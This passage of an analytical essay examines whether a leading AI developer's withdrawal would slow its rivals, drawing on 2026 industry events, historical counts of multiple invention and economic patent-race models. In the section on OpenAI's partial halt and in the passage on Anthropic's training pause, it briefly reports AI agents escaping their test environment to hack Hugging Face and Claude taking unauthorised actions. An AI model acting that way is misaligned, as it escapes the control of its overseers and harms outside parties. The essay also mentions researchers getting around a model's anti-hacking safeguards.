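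The critic replied that three to five months was if anything too low, because an earlier hit product brings in investment, researchers and demand for chips sooner, and these speed up everything that follows. The size of this effect depends on what investors respond to. If competition brought ChatGPT forward by four months and investors were waiting for any popular AI product, the surge in investment also came four months earlier. If they cared about how capable the best model was, its timing hardly changed, because GPT-4 would have come out in March 2023 regardless. The objector thought the truth was somewhere in between, and also doubted that bringing events forward by three months could bring the final result forward by more than three, if all of them were going to happen anyway.

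In that case the critic's figure is closer to an upper limit than a lower one, at least for the effect of a single early release. The critic's best reply was the more general point that people who say "others would have done it anyway" are usually too sure of it. Each additional serious company makes others more likely to invest, and such effects are hard to calculate in advance.

Even if the estimate was right for 2023, it is weak evidence about the effect of a withdrawal now. The objector had been more worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, but thought one more company could add much less of it once ChatGPT was out. Since then, many more companies have joined the race and the leaders have increased their spending several-fold.

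### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally provided a weak test of the claim by taking a leader's best product off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* describes it as the most capable model released to the public until then. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order came after Amazon researchers reported getting around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

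Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said the company's other models would stay on sale. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

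If fear of Anthropic had been driving its rivals, they might have slowed down a little in those 19 days. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) lists what they released. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, but only to about 20 organisations, because the government had asked it to limit the release. It would have preferred a wider one. OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to everyone on July 9, the same week that Meta and SpaceX's AI division updated their own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

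Fable 5's absence can't explain most of the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had planned to release in June. Missing that date seems to fit the claim, since a company can take longer to polish its product while its rival's best model is off the market. But Google still had not released the model in early September, two months after Fable 5 came back, and it attributed the delay to feedback from early testers.

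The rivals' combined spending plans rose over the summer. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a blog post on the industry's capital expenditure, compares what four large companies said they would spend in 2026:

| Company | Plan in April | Plan in July | Change, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | +10% |
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | +8% |
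| Meta | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | +2% |
| Microsoft | $190 billion | $175 billion | −8% |

The blog adds that, by another count, Microsoft's plan was still $190 billion. None of these changes looks like a response to Anthropic's trouble. Alphabet raised its budget to meet demand, according to w.media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet's 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026). Amazon cited rising memory prices, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* (2026), so part of its extra $20 billion will cover higher prices rather than more equipment.

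The removal was also very different from a withdrawal. Anthropic continued its research and expected to offer its models again, and its rivals had no reason to think it had stopped competing. Their lack of reaction shows only that they don't adjust their research from week to week according to which models a competitor is selling.

### OpenAI's partial halt

OpenAI's slowdown that summer came closer to a withdrawal because it affected research. After its agents escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research machines for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly and checked the rest piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest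 models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication, as were many other tasks involving Astra. New monitoring increased the compute needed for the work it covered by roughly 20 percent. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Competitors continued to release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, three days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, too soon to have been a response. On September 1 it introduced updated versions of Fable and Mythos, which made fewer mistaken refusals and included changes to address complaints about cost. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

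The clearest competitive response that summer was lower prices. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80 percent, and Anthropic advertised Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributed the cuts to cheap Chinese models. Lower prices don't speed up research, and they may leave less money for it.

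Anthropic also paused some training during part of OpenAI's pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI's slowdown may have made it easier for Anthropic to pause, but Anthropic had disclosed unauthorised actions by Claude in July, which would have been reason enough. Both companies reported similar accidents that month, so nobody can tell from this case whether one company's restraint led to the other's.

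The partial halt was short, and OpenAI never suggested it would leave the market. On August 10 it said it would eventually release Astra (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026), and it did so 24 days later. It had built the model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Rivals that expected the release had good reason to continue as before. Astra's strong sales in September also suggest a leading company can slow some of its research for a few weeks without losing its customers.

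People inside the companies think competition matters more than these two tests suggest. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September because he believed that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He could see what drives the company's decisions better than outsiders could, but staff who feel rushed by a rival can't easily tell how fast they would be working without it. The pressure might hardly drop if one company left, because Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would still be competing. In the same article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

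### Where the customers and investors would go

A withdrawal could also make rivals spend more. In July Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. If Anthropic shut down and OpenAI won half of its business, OpenAI's revenue would rise by about 80 percent. If rivals won all of Anthropic's business and spent the same share of that revenue on research as Anthropic had, their combined research spending would rise by the amount Anthropic had been spending.

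However, some of the money would disappear, because customers might choose a cheaper model. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) gives the price of a million output tokens as $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A customer who switched from Fable 5 to V4 Pro and used the same number of tokens would spend 93 percent less, so DeepSeek would gain very little money to spend on research.

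Gordon found early signs of such a shift during the June removal. Shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30 percent on the first trading day after the American order, although the company had also just released GLM-5.2. Z.ai used the removal to advertise its own models as ones that nobody could take away. Japan hinted that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, and analysts expected other governments to spend more on their own models. Much of this was a reaction to American export controls, which had shown foreign customers that they could lose access overnight. A company that withdrew by choice and gave plenty of notice would alarm them less, but they would still need another supplier.

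Investors' response is harder to predict. They might move their money to the remaining leaders, which would have one fewer competitor and could charge more. But if a company with $65 billion in annual revenue stopped because it considered its own research too dangerous, some investors might expect strict regulation and put their money elsewhere. The effect on rivals would also depend on the kind of withdrawal. A developer that halted its research but kept selling its models would keep most of its customers at first, then gradually lose them as its models fell behind.

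New customers could even slow a rival's research for a while. Serving them takes chips, and a rival with none to spare would have to divert chips from its experiments or turn customers away. It could avoid this choice by also taking over the departing company's chips, but only if they arrived at about the same time as the customers.

### Spending that companies can no longer cancel

Even rivals that wanted to spend less after a leader's exit could not do so quickly. EMARKETER reports that Meta's obligations for future data-centre leases rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, and that its future commitments of all kinds are close to $700 billion, about five times what it plans to invest in 2026. Alphabet has told investors to expect a significant increase in its investment in 2027. The data centres will open and the chips will arrive whether or not Anthropic or OpenAI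 is still competing, and the companies that ordered them will want to use them.

Rivals could not spend much more at short notice either, because memory chips are scarce and data centres take a long time to build. Their total compute would therefore change little in the first year or so after a withdrawal, apart from any chips they took over. They could more easily change how long they test a model before releasing it, or how they divide their chips between research and customers.

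Because rivals have already signed contracts for some of their spending, the loss of competitive pressure delays near capabilities less than distant ones. Suppose a leader's exit eventually makes its rivals 5 percent slower, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the slowdown starts at once, a capability that was three years away arrives about 58 days late. If existing contracts keep the rivals at full speed for the first two years, only the last year of progress takes longer, and the delay is 19 days. This effect doesn't delay a capability that was less than two years away.

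## How often inventions had a second inventor close behind

Even if rivals don't cut their spending, they may take a long time to find what the leader would have found had it not withdrawn. Historians and economists have counted how often a second inventor was close behind the first. Their counts give a rough base rate for replaceability, the degree to which others would produce the same result at about the same time if one producer stopped.

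### The claim that inventions are inevitable

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever is working on it. According to Kelly (2010) in *Convergence*, they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, and found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* reports that in most cases the independent inventions came within a decade of each other. A ten-year gap is short for steamboats, but it is far too long to support the claim that another AI developer would soon take over.

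The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that solitary discovery is the exception. Some discoveries look solitary only because other scientists dropped the problem when they heard somebody had solved it. According to *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (Bikard, 2013), Merton and Elinor Barber collected 264 cases but never published the list.

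Two years later, Merton (1963) added a qualification in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. If funders reduce the number of scientists working on it, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. If one of three leading AI developers stopped, the number of serious attempts would fall in the same way.

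Bikard describes a model by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price that gives a sense of the size of the effect. A thousand blindfolded men each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one and 264 get two or more. If a third of the men go home, about 513 apples stay on the tree instead of 368. The number picked falls by 23 percent rather than by a third, because some of the absent men would have reached for an apple that somebody else also chose. Researchers don't choose problems at random. The loss is smaller if they all pursue the most promising problems, and larger if they avoid working on the same ones.

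Mark Lemley, a law professor, applied the idea to patents. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), he argued that more than one inventor produced almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, and that the true exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) that Lemley had the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, the Selden car patent, Watt's steam engine and penicillin. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complained that the critique was full of personal attacks. Because specialists disagree about whether even the most famous inventors had close rivals, a count that relies on such cases will have a wide margin of error.

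The best recent count for major inventions is *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) by Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology. Potter took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other inventors of each. In 105 cases, somebody else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked or made a serious attempt to build one. In 72 cases, or 38 percent, somebody else had succeeded or come close. Potter was surprised that this share was so high, though it is well short of "almost all". It varied little between fields such as chemistry and electronics.

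### Rates in modern science

The economist Matt Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's prove only that multiple discovery is possible. Measuring how common it is requires counting all discoveries, including those with a single discoverer.

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each result in a shared database before publication. Because the database keeps each deposit secret until the paper comes out, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) could identify cases in which two teams had worked out the structure of the same or a very similar protein without seeing each other's results. It found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. A team that had finished its work had roughly a 3 percent chance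 of losing a race before publication.

The scientists themselves thought rivals were much closer. The 822 whom Hill and Stein surveyed guessed, on average, that they had a 27 percent chance of losing to a rival. AI companies watch each other far more closely than these laboratories do, so their staff may judge better. Still, the survey is a reason for caution when people in a competitive field say that somebody else is about to reach the same result.

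Other evidence gives similar or lower rates. Clancy describes a 1966 survey in which 63 percent of scientists said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had happened on their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5 percent. Official disputes between people who claimed the same invention affected only about 0.02 percent of successful American patent applications.

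Clancy then estimates how long a discovery would be delayed if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 3 percent chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent. With a 2 percent chance each year, that figure is 67 percent. By this estimate, nobody else would make the discoveries in most ordinary papers for at least 20 years.

But important ideas attract more people. Papers from Hill and Stein's races received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody rediscovers it within 20 years is 12 percent. Clancy concludes that someone else would have found most important ideas, but not most details. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody recognises beforehand. Potter's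 count casts some doubt on this, because Potter included such inventions and still found many rivals, though without counting those inventions separately.

### The time between the first inventor and the second

Estimates of delay depend more on how the gaps between first and second inventors are distributed than on the share of inventions that had a second inventor. Suppose half of all inventions have a rival three weeks behind and the other half have no rival within five years. A leader's withdrawal would then cause a delay of only three weeks half the time, but the average delay would be at least two and a half years. The table shows how widely the gaps vary among famous cases.

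| Invention | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Newton, 1665–66 | Leibniz, 1675 | About 10 years |
| Natural selection | Darwin's essay, 1844 | Wallace's paper, 1858 | 14 years |
| Telephone | Bell's patent application, February 14, 1876 | Gray's notice to the patent office, same day | A few hours |
| Turbojet flight | Germany, August 27, 1939 | Britain, May 15, 1941 | 21 months |

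The gap between the first and second inventor depends on which events one counts. Newton worked out calculus first but kept it mostly to himself, and Leibniz published in 1684. If Newton had never done the work, calculus would still have been in print in 1684. But if private results count, as unreleased models count toward the frontier, his absence would have delayed calculus by about ten years.

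Darwin also delayed publishing his theory until 1858, when Wallace sent him a paper with the same theory. Without Darwin, the theory would have appeared in print at about the same time, but without *On the Origin of Species*, and Wallace might have needed many years to gather as much evidence. A short statement of an idea is much easier to replace than the work that makes it convincing or useful.

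The telephone's gap of a few hours is also misleading. Elisha Gray, a telegraph expert, saw more commercial promise in sending several telegraph messages over one wire, so he worked on that instead of contesting Bell's patent. If Bell had dropped out, Gray or somebody else would probably have built a telephone soon, but not necessarily that spring.

Some inventions arrive long after they become possible. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across a loom by pulling a cord instead of passing it by hand. It needed only wood, cord and a type of loom that Europeans had used for centuries. Many weavers would have benefited from it, but nobody is known to have built one earlier. As a more recent example from mathematics, Clancy cites Persi Diaconis, an American mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when the Cold War ended, and then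 learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

Gaps in modern science look much shorter. Bikard searched for "paper twins", pairs of papers that report the same discovery. The two papers had to have no author in common, more than half of the articles that cited either one had to cite both, and those that cited both had to list them side by side in the same parenthesis every time. Bikard's program found 720 pairs, published an average of 1.8 months apart. In one case, teams in San Diego, Philadelphia and Seattle each found that one type of immune cell needs help from another to remember an infection. They submitted their papers on December 3, 2002, January 13, 2003 and February 11, 2003, before any of the three had appeared. Without the San Diego team, the result would have reached a journal 41 days later.

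The 1.8-month average is not a reliable estimate of the typical gap. Bikard's method excluded pairs that appeared more than one calendar year apart, and journals had published 267 of the 720 pairs in the same issue, sometimes deliberately so that the teams could share the credit. Above all, the average covers only discoveries that somebody else also made. In Potter's count, 118 of the 190 inventions had no second success or near-success, so the median gap for the whole list is unknown.

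### Why a recorded gap can differ from the delay

After a team publishes, its rivals can read the paper, so later versions are usually imitations rather than independent inventions. Researchers can therefore observe the gap between two independent inventions only when the second inventor finishes before hearing of the first. If a rival would have needed three years but hears of the result after three months, the three-year gap is never recorded. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner, two sociologists whom Bikard cites, argued that multiple discoveries become rarer and closer together as communication improves. In AI, where news spreads within days, nearly all recorded gaps will be short, even for ideas that would otherwise have taken years to rediscover.

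Losing a race can also slow the runner-up. Hill and Stein found that teams scooped before depositing their results took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams scooped afterwards. The teams scooped before depositing added further structures and new analysis, since their original result was no longer new. Many of them would presumably have finished sooner if the winner had withdrawn. The Soviet Union gave up on landing people on the Moon after the Americans succeeded in 1969. No second country has done it in the more than 57 years since, but one would probably have done it much sooner without the American programme.

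Loose definitions make close rivals look more common than they are. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas had treated different inventions of the same type as a single invention. The inventors they credited with the electric telegraph, he argued, had built quite different machines. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea similar to the transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent. He counts as another inventor in Potter's broadest category, but he probably never built one, and almost certainly could not have with the materials of the time.

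Some second inventors had learned from the first. Thomas Hancock patented a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently began working on it only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Potter tried to exclude such cases but admits that it is sometimes impossible to tell which they are. Counting Hancock as a replacement for Goodyear would lead us to underestimate how much later vulcanisation would have arrived without Goodyear.

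Errors from rivals who quit or slow down make inventors look less replaceable than they were, while errors from borrowed ideas and loose definitions make them look more replaceable. Nobody has worked out the net effect, so the safest use of the historical record is probably to rule out extreme claims, such as that every important invention has a rival weeks behind or that none does.

### Near-simultaneous results in AI

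Separate groups of AI researchers have sometimes published nearly the same invention within weeks of one another. On December 20, 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. Three researchers at DeepMind posted essentially the same method 27 days later. In the autumn of 2014, at least five groups, including teams at Google, Microsoft and Stanford, released systems that wrote captions for photographs. Most of their papers appeared within a few weeks of one another.

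The captioning systems combined two recently published advances, one in recognising images and one in translating text. Ogburn and Thomas would have called the combination inevitable. But a large conference also had a submission deadline that November, which probably pushed several of the papers into the same few weeks.

A shared date had an even stronger effect in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced two days apart that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each scoring 35 points out of 42. Both companies had waited for the same annual exam, and either might have been ready months earlier, so we can tell almost nothing from the two-day gap about which had the ability first, or by how much.

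Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, perhaps the most valuable single idea in modern AI, in June 2017. Other groups were working on related designs, but none is known to have had an equivalent ready. Once the transformer was published, nobody needed to invent it again, so there is no record of how long a second inventor would have taken. Without the paper, researchers might have reached something similar within a year, or might have spent several years improving older networks.

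### One idea or a large project

A frontier model combines many ideas, but it is also a large engineering project that few organisations can afford. The gap between the first and second to complete such projects has also varied widely. The Soviet Tu-144, the first supersonic airliner, flew on December 31, 1968, and Concorde followed 61 days later. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even though spies had given it the American design. Physicists in several countries had understood the basic idea by 1940, so the gap came mostly from materials, factories and money.

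The airliners came so close together because both sides had committed themselves years earlier. This is the better comparison for the leading AI developers, each of which already has researchers, chips and a next model in preparation. Clancy's 2 to 3 percent a year is a poor guide to them as a group because it averages over projects that mostly had no competitor, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are known to be competing. If one of them withdrew, the delay would depend on how far along the other two were. The bomb is a closer match for a joint withdrawal by all three, because the next developers would know roughly what to build but would be short of chips.

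The historical rates are more useful for the individual ideas inside a model. If a company stops trying to build a better coding agent, several others are still working on the problem because its value is obvious. But the company may also abandon an odd experiment that would have mattered a great deal and that no other company would have thought worth the computing power.

Secrecy could increase the number of such ideas. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which largely cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' papers grew less similar in topic each year until the war ended. AI companies are much less isolated, since their staff change jobs and can use each other's products. But if they keep publishing less, their research may diverge too, and a company that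 withdraws would take with it more ideas that nobody else is close to finding.

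## What economic models of innovation races predict

Historical records can't show how the other inventors would have behaved if the first had dropped out. Economists have studied this with models of patent races, in which several firms compete to be first with the same invention. The simplest model gives a formula for the delay, and later models show how rivals' reactions change it.

### The simplest race

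Suppose that N developers are trying to reach the same capability. Each has a hazard rate *h*, the chance per month that it succeeds if it hasn't yet. The rate never changes, and one developer's luck has no effect on another's. The chance that a given developer is still trying after *t* months is e^(−ht), so the chance that all of them are is e^(−Nht). The hazard rates therefore add up, and the expected wait for the first success is

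T = 1/(Nh)

If one developer withdraws and the others carry on as before, the expected wait becomes 1/((N − 1)h), or TN/(N − 1), so

delay = T/(N − 1)

If T is 12 months, losing one of five developers causes a three-month delay, and losing one of three causes a six-month delay.

These averages cover very different outcomes. If three developers are equal, the one that withdraws would have come first a third of the time. In those cases, the other two need another 18 months on average. Otherwise, the withdrawal causes no delay, so the overall average is six months. In any race where rivals don't react, the average delay is the chance that the departing developer would have been first, multiplied by its average lead over the next one when it is first.

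Developers are rarely equal. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, notes that a firm's chance of winning this kind of race is its share of the total hazard rate. If the departing developer's share is *s*,

delay = T × s/(1 − s)

If T is still 12 months, losing a developer with half the total hazard rate causes a one-year delay, and losing one with a tenth of it causes a delay of about 40 days.

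The delay is shorter if the developers all follow the same approach, because they then tend to succeed or fail together. Vickers represents this with a parameter σ, which is 0 if their luck is independent and 1 if it is identical. For equal developers,

delay = T × [(N/(N − 1))^(1 − σ) − 1]

If σ is 0.5, losing one of five developers causes a delay of 1.4 months instead of three, and losing one of three causes a delay of 2.7 months instead of six. If σ is 1, the withdrawal causes no delay, because the developer was only duplicating the others' work. There is also no delay if all the developers are waiting for the same input, as in the earlier chip factory example. The leading AI developers all train large transformers with broadly similar methods, so σ is probably well above zero, but nobody has measured it.

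### Rivals that change their effort

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm chooses how much to invest in a research programme and pays the full amount at the start. The size of the programme sets the firm's hazard rate, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning but not the cost of its programme, so each firm invests less. Total investment still rises, and the invention arrives sooner on average. With one firm fewer, the others invest more and make up part of the lost investment.

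A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed how firms pay for research in a paper with the same main title, *Market Structure and Innovation*. Apart from a fixed cost at the start, their firms pay as they go and stop as soon as one of them wins. This change reverses the earlier result, and each firm now invests more when it has more rivals and less when one leaves.

The reversal occurs because extra rivals shorten the race. If a firm pays by the month, a shorter race lowers both the total cost of a bigger research budget and its expected return. If it pays everything at the start, only the return falls. Put another way, winning ends the race, so a firm that pays by the month compares the prize with what it could expect from continuing. When it has few rivals, its prospects are good even if it doesn't win soon, so it gains less from winning sooner.

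The table gives the delays when T is 12 months, the cost of effort rises with its square, and firms don't discount the future.

| Model | Delay if one of five leaves | Delay if one of three leaves | Change in each remaining firm's effort, one of three leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effort | 3.0 months | 6.0 months | None |
| Loury | 1.9 months | 5.0 months | +6% |
| Lee and Wilde | 3.6 months | 9.6 months | −17% |

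A rise in a firm's total spending can give the false impression that it has stepped up its research. In the last row, when one of three firms leaves, each remaining firm spends 31 percent less per month, but the race lasts 80 percent longer, so each firm's total spending rises by 25 percent.

AI companies have both upfront and running costs. Their long chip contracts resemble a single payment at the start of the race, while salaries and short-term compute resemble a monthly bill. Vickers sketched a model with both kinds of cost and could not say in general whether more rivals would raise or lower each firm's spending. The models also compare a race that began with three firms to one that began with two, so they don't directly cover a firm leaving midway. If a firm dropped out halfway through the race in Loury's model, the others would already have paid, and their effort would stay the same.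 Since AI companies have committed much of their spending years ahead, it is probably best to assume that the remaining companies' effort would not change for capabilities a year or so away.

The models also allow new firms to enter. In Loury's model, firms keep entering as long as they expect a profit, so a departure makes room for a newcomer, like the next applicant for the job in Glover's example. However, few newcomers could take a leading AI developer's place.

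*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adapts the race to AI companies. In this model, a company that does more capabilities research is more likely to win the prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy everybody's stake. Three racing companies in the model take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down, but not all the way to the limit. In the main version, each company races harder when it has more competitors, as in Lee and Wilde's model.

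Gan took the assumption of 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that speed. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. In the model, halving the share of compute that goes to research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the 18 months to only about 22, because the companies' total compute keeps growing. Even a strong reaction by rivals might therefore change the delay by only a few months.

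### Leads and leapfrogging

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a firm that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that has just started. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that this is hardly a race, because no firm can get ahead. They assumed instead that a firm's hazard rate grows with its experience, and that both firms lose money if both stay in until the end.

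In this model, even a tiny head start can decide the race. Once a firm has enough experience, continuing is worthwhile even against an active rival. The firm that started first reaches this point first, and the second firm would then have to give up. The second firm foresees this, so it gives up at once to save money.

The argument fails if the follower can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways this can happen. The invention may require a preliminary discovery, which the follower might make first by luck. Or each firm may learn of its rival's progress only after a lag, so the follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the lag shrinks to zero, the follower again drops out immediately.

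Both conditions for continued competition hold at the AI frontier. The lead has changed hands several times since August 2025, and companies have kept strong models secret for weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all still competing, so the leader's withdrawal would cause a shorter delay than if its rivals had given up and had to start again.

Other models cover how hard firms work when they are ahead or behind. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner of a race between two firms often behaves as if it had no rival, in which case the loser's withdrawal changes nothing. Their model left out technological uncertainty. When they added it in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader worked harder than the follower, and both worked harder as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the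 same two results in a two-stage race.

If these results carry over to three companies, the delay caused by the leader's withdrawal depends partly on the gap between the two that remain. If they are level, each has a strong reason to keep working hard, but if one is far ahead, it may ease off and lengthen the delay. A leader that withdrew after one competitor had fallen behind could therefore cause a longer delay than one that withdrew when all three were close together.

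### Competition across industries

These models make different predictions about whether firms innovate more when they have more competition. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied this question in *Competition and Innovation*, using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by each industry's average profit margin, with thinner margins indicating more competition.

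The relationship between competition and innovation was an inverted U, with innovation highest when margins were about 5 percent of sales. In the study's preferred estimate, an industry with margins of 10 percent had about 36 percent fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin had about 44 percent fewer. Innovation can itself change an industry's margins, so the study also used changes in competition that came from outside the industry, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and again found an inverted U.

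In this model, competition encourages firms with equally good technology to innovate but discourages firms that have fallen behind. Level firms earn little when they compete fiercely, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A laggard can only hope to draw level, and fierce competition makes being level less profitable. When competition is weak, most industries consist of level firms, so more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already intense, most industries have a leader and a laggard, and more competition discourages the laggard from innovating.

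The leading AI developers are close to level, which suggests that they would innovate less after a competitor left. Aghion and colleagues also found that the inverted U was steeper in industries whose firms had similar technology. But they measure competition by profit margins, and one company's exit need not change margins much when two other leaders and several cheaper Chinese developers remain. If competition at the frontier is past the peak of the curve, an exit could speed up the remaining developers. The inverted U is therefore a reason to doubt any simple rule, but it doesn't show whether AI companies would speed up or slow down.

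### Intel without AMD

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) asked what would have happened in the PC processor industry without AMD. Intel and AMD sold 95 percent of the processors in personal computers, and they had quarterly data on both companies from 1993 to 2004. Processors suit this kind of study because standard tests measure their speed directly.

Goettler and Gordon built a model in which each company sets a price and a research budget every quarter. A larger budget raises the chance of moving one step up in speed, and a company that is behind finds the next step easier because it can learn from the leader. Buyers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better and cheaper. Goettler and Gordon estimated buyers' preferences and the companies' research efficiency by matching the model's average prices, market shares and rates of improvement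 to the real ones. They then ran the model again without AMD.

In the model, processors would have improved 4.2 percent faster without AMD, so an improvement that took a year in the real industry would have arrived about two weeks sooner. The industry would have spent twice as much on research for this small gain, $1.67 billion a quarter instead of $830 million. Prices would have been 50 percent higher, and consumers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year.

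In the model, Intel innovates more without AMD because processors last for years. A monopolist still competes with the processors it has already sold, and it can persuade their owners to upgrade only by offering something better. Without AMD, Intel can also charge more for each upgrade, so innovation is more profitable.

The result reverses in some versions of the model. If many first-time buyers arrive, the monopolist depends less on upgrades and innovates less than two competitors would. Two competitors also innovate more when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. The result also reverses when a lagging firm can learn only 40 percent of the estimated amount from the leader. In that case, two equal competitors improve their processors 11 percent faster than a monopolist, so the progress they make in a year would take the monopolist about six weeks longer.

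AI has gained many new customers, which favours competition. Customers also rent AI models rather than own them, so a developer doesn't compete with its own past sales. The Intel result may still apply, because when Goettler and Gordon made processors wear out faster in their model, innovation fell more with two firms than with one.

The comparison has two larger limits. Goettler and Gordon simulated a world in which AMD had never existed, rather than one in which it left after years of competition. AMD was also behind Intel for most of the period, so its absence is weak evidence about the effect of losing a leader. Still, the remaining firm sped up or slowed down only modestly in these simulations.

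### How AI differs from a patent race

A patent race has one winner, but several AI companies can sell similar models at the same time. A developer that comes second still earns a lot of money, so it has less reason to give up when it falls behind or to relax when a competitor leaves. After a withdrawal, rivals should therefore speed up or slow down less than patent-race models predict.

Progress in AI also comes in many small steps. If three equal developers were each trying for a single breakthrough, and the first success was expected in 12 months, the second would come 18 months after the first on average. The seven record-setting models compared earlier kept their lead over other companies for an average of only 50 days. If the capability instead requires 100 small steps, and each developer has to make all of them itself, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. With the first developer still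 expected to finish in 12 months, the second finishes about 33 days later on average, and losing one of the three causes an average delay of only 11 days. At the same pace, the average delay for a capability four years away is only about three weeks.

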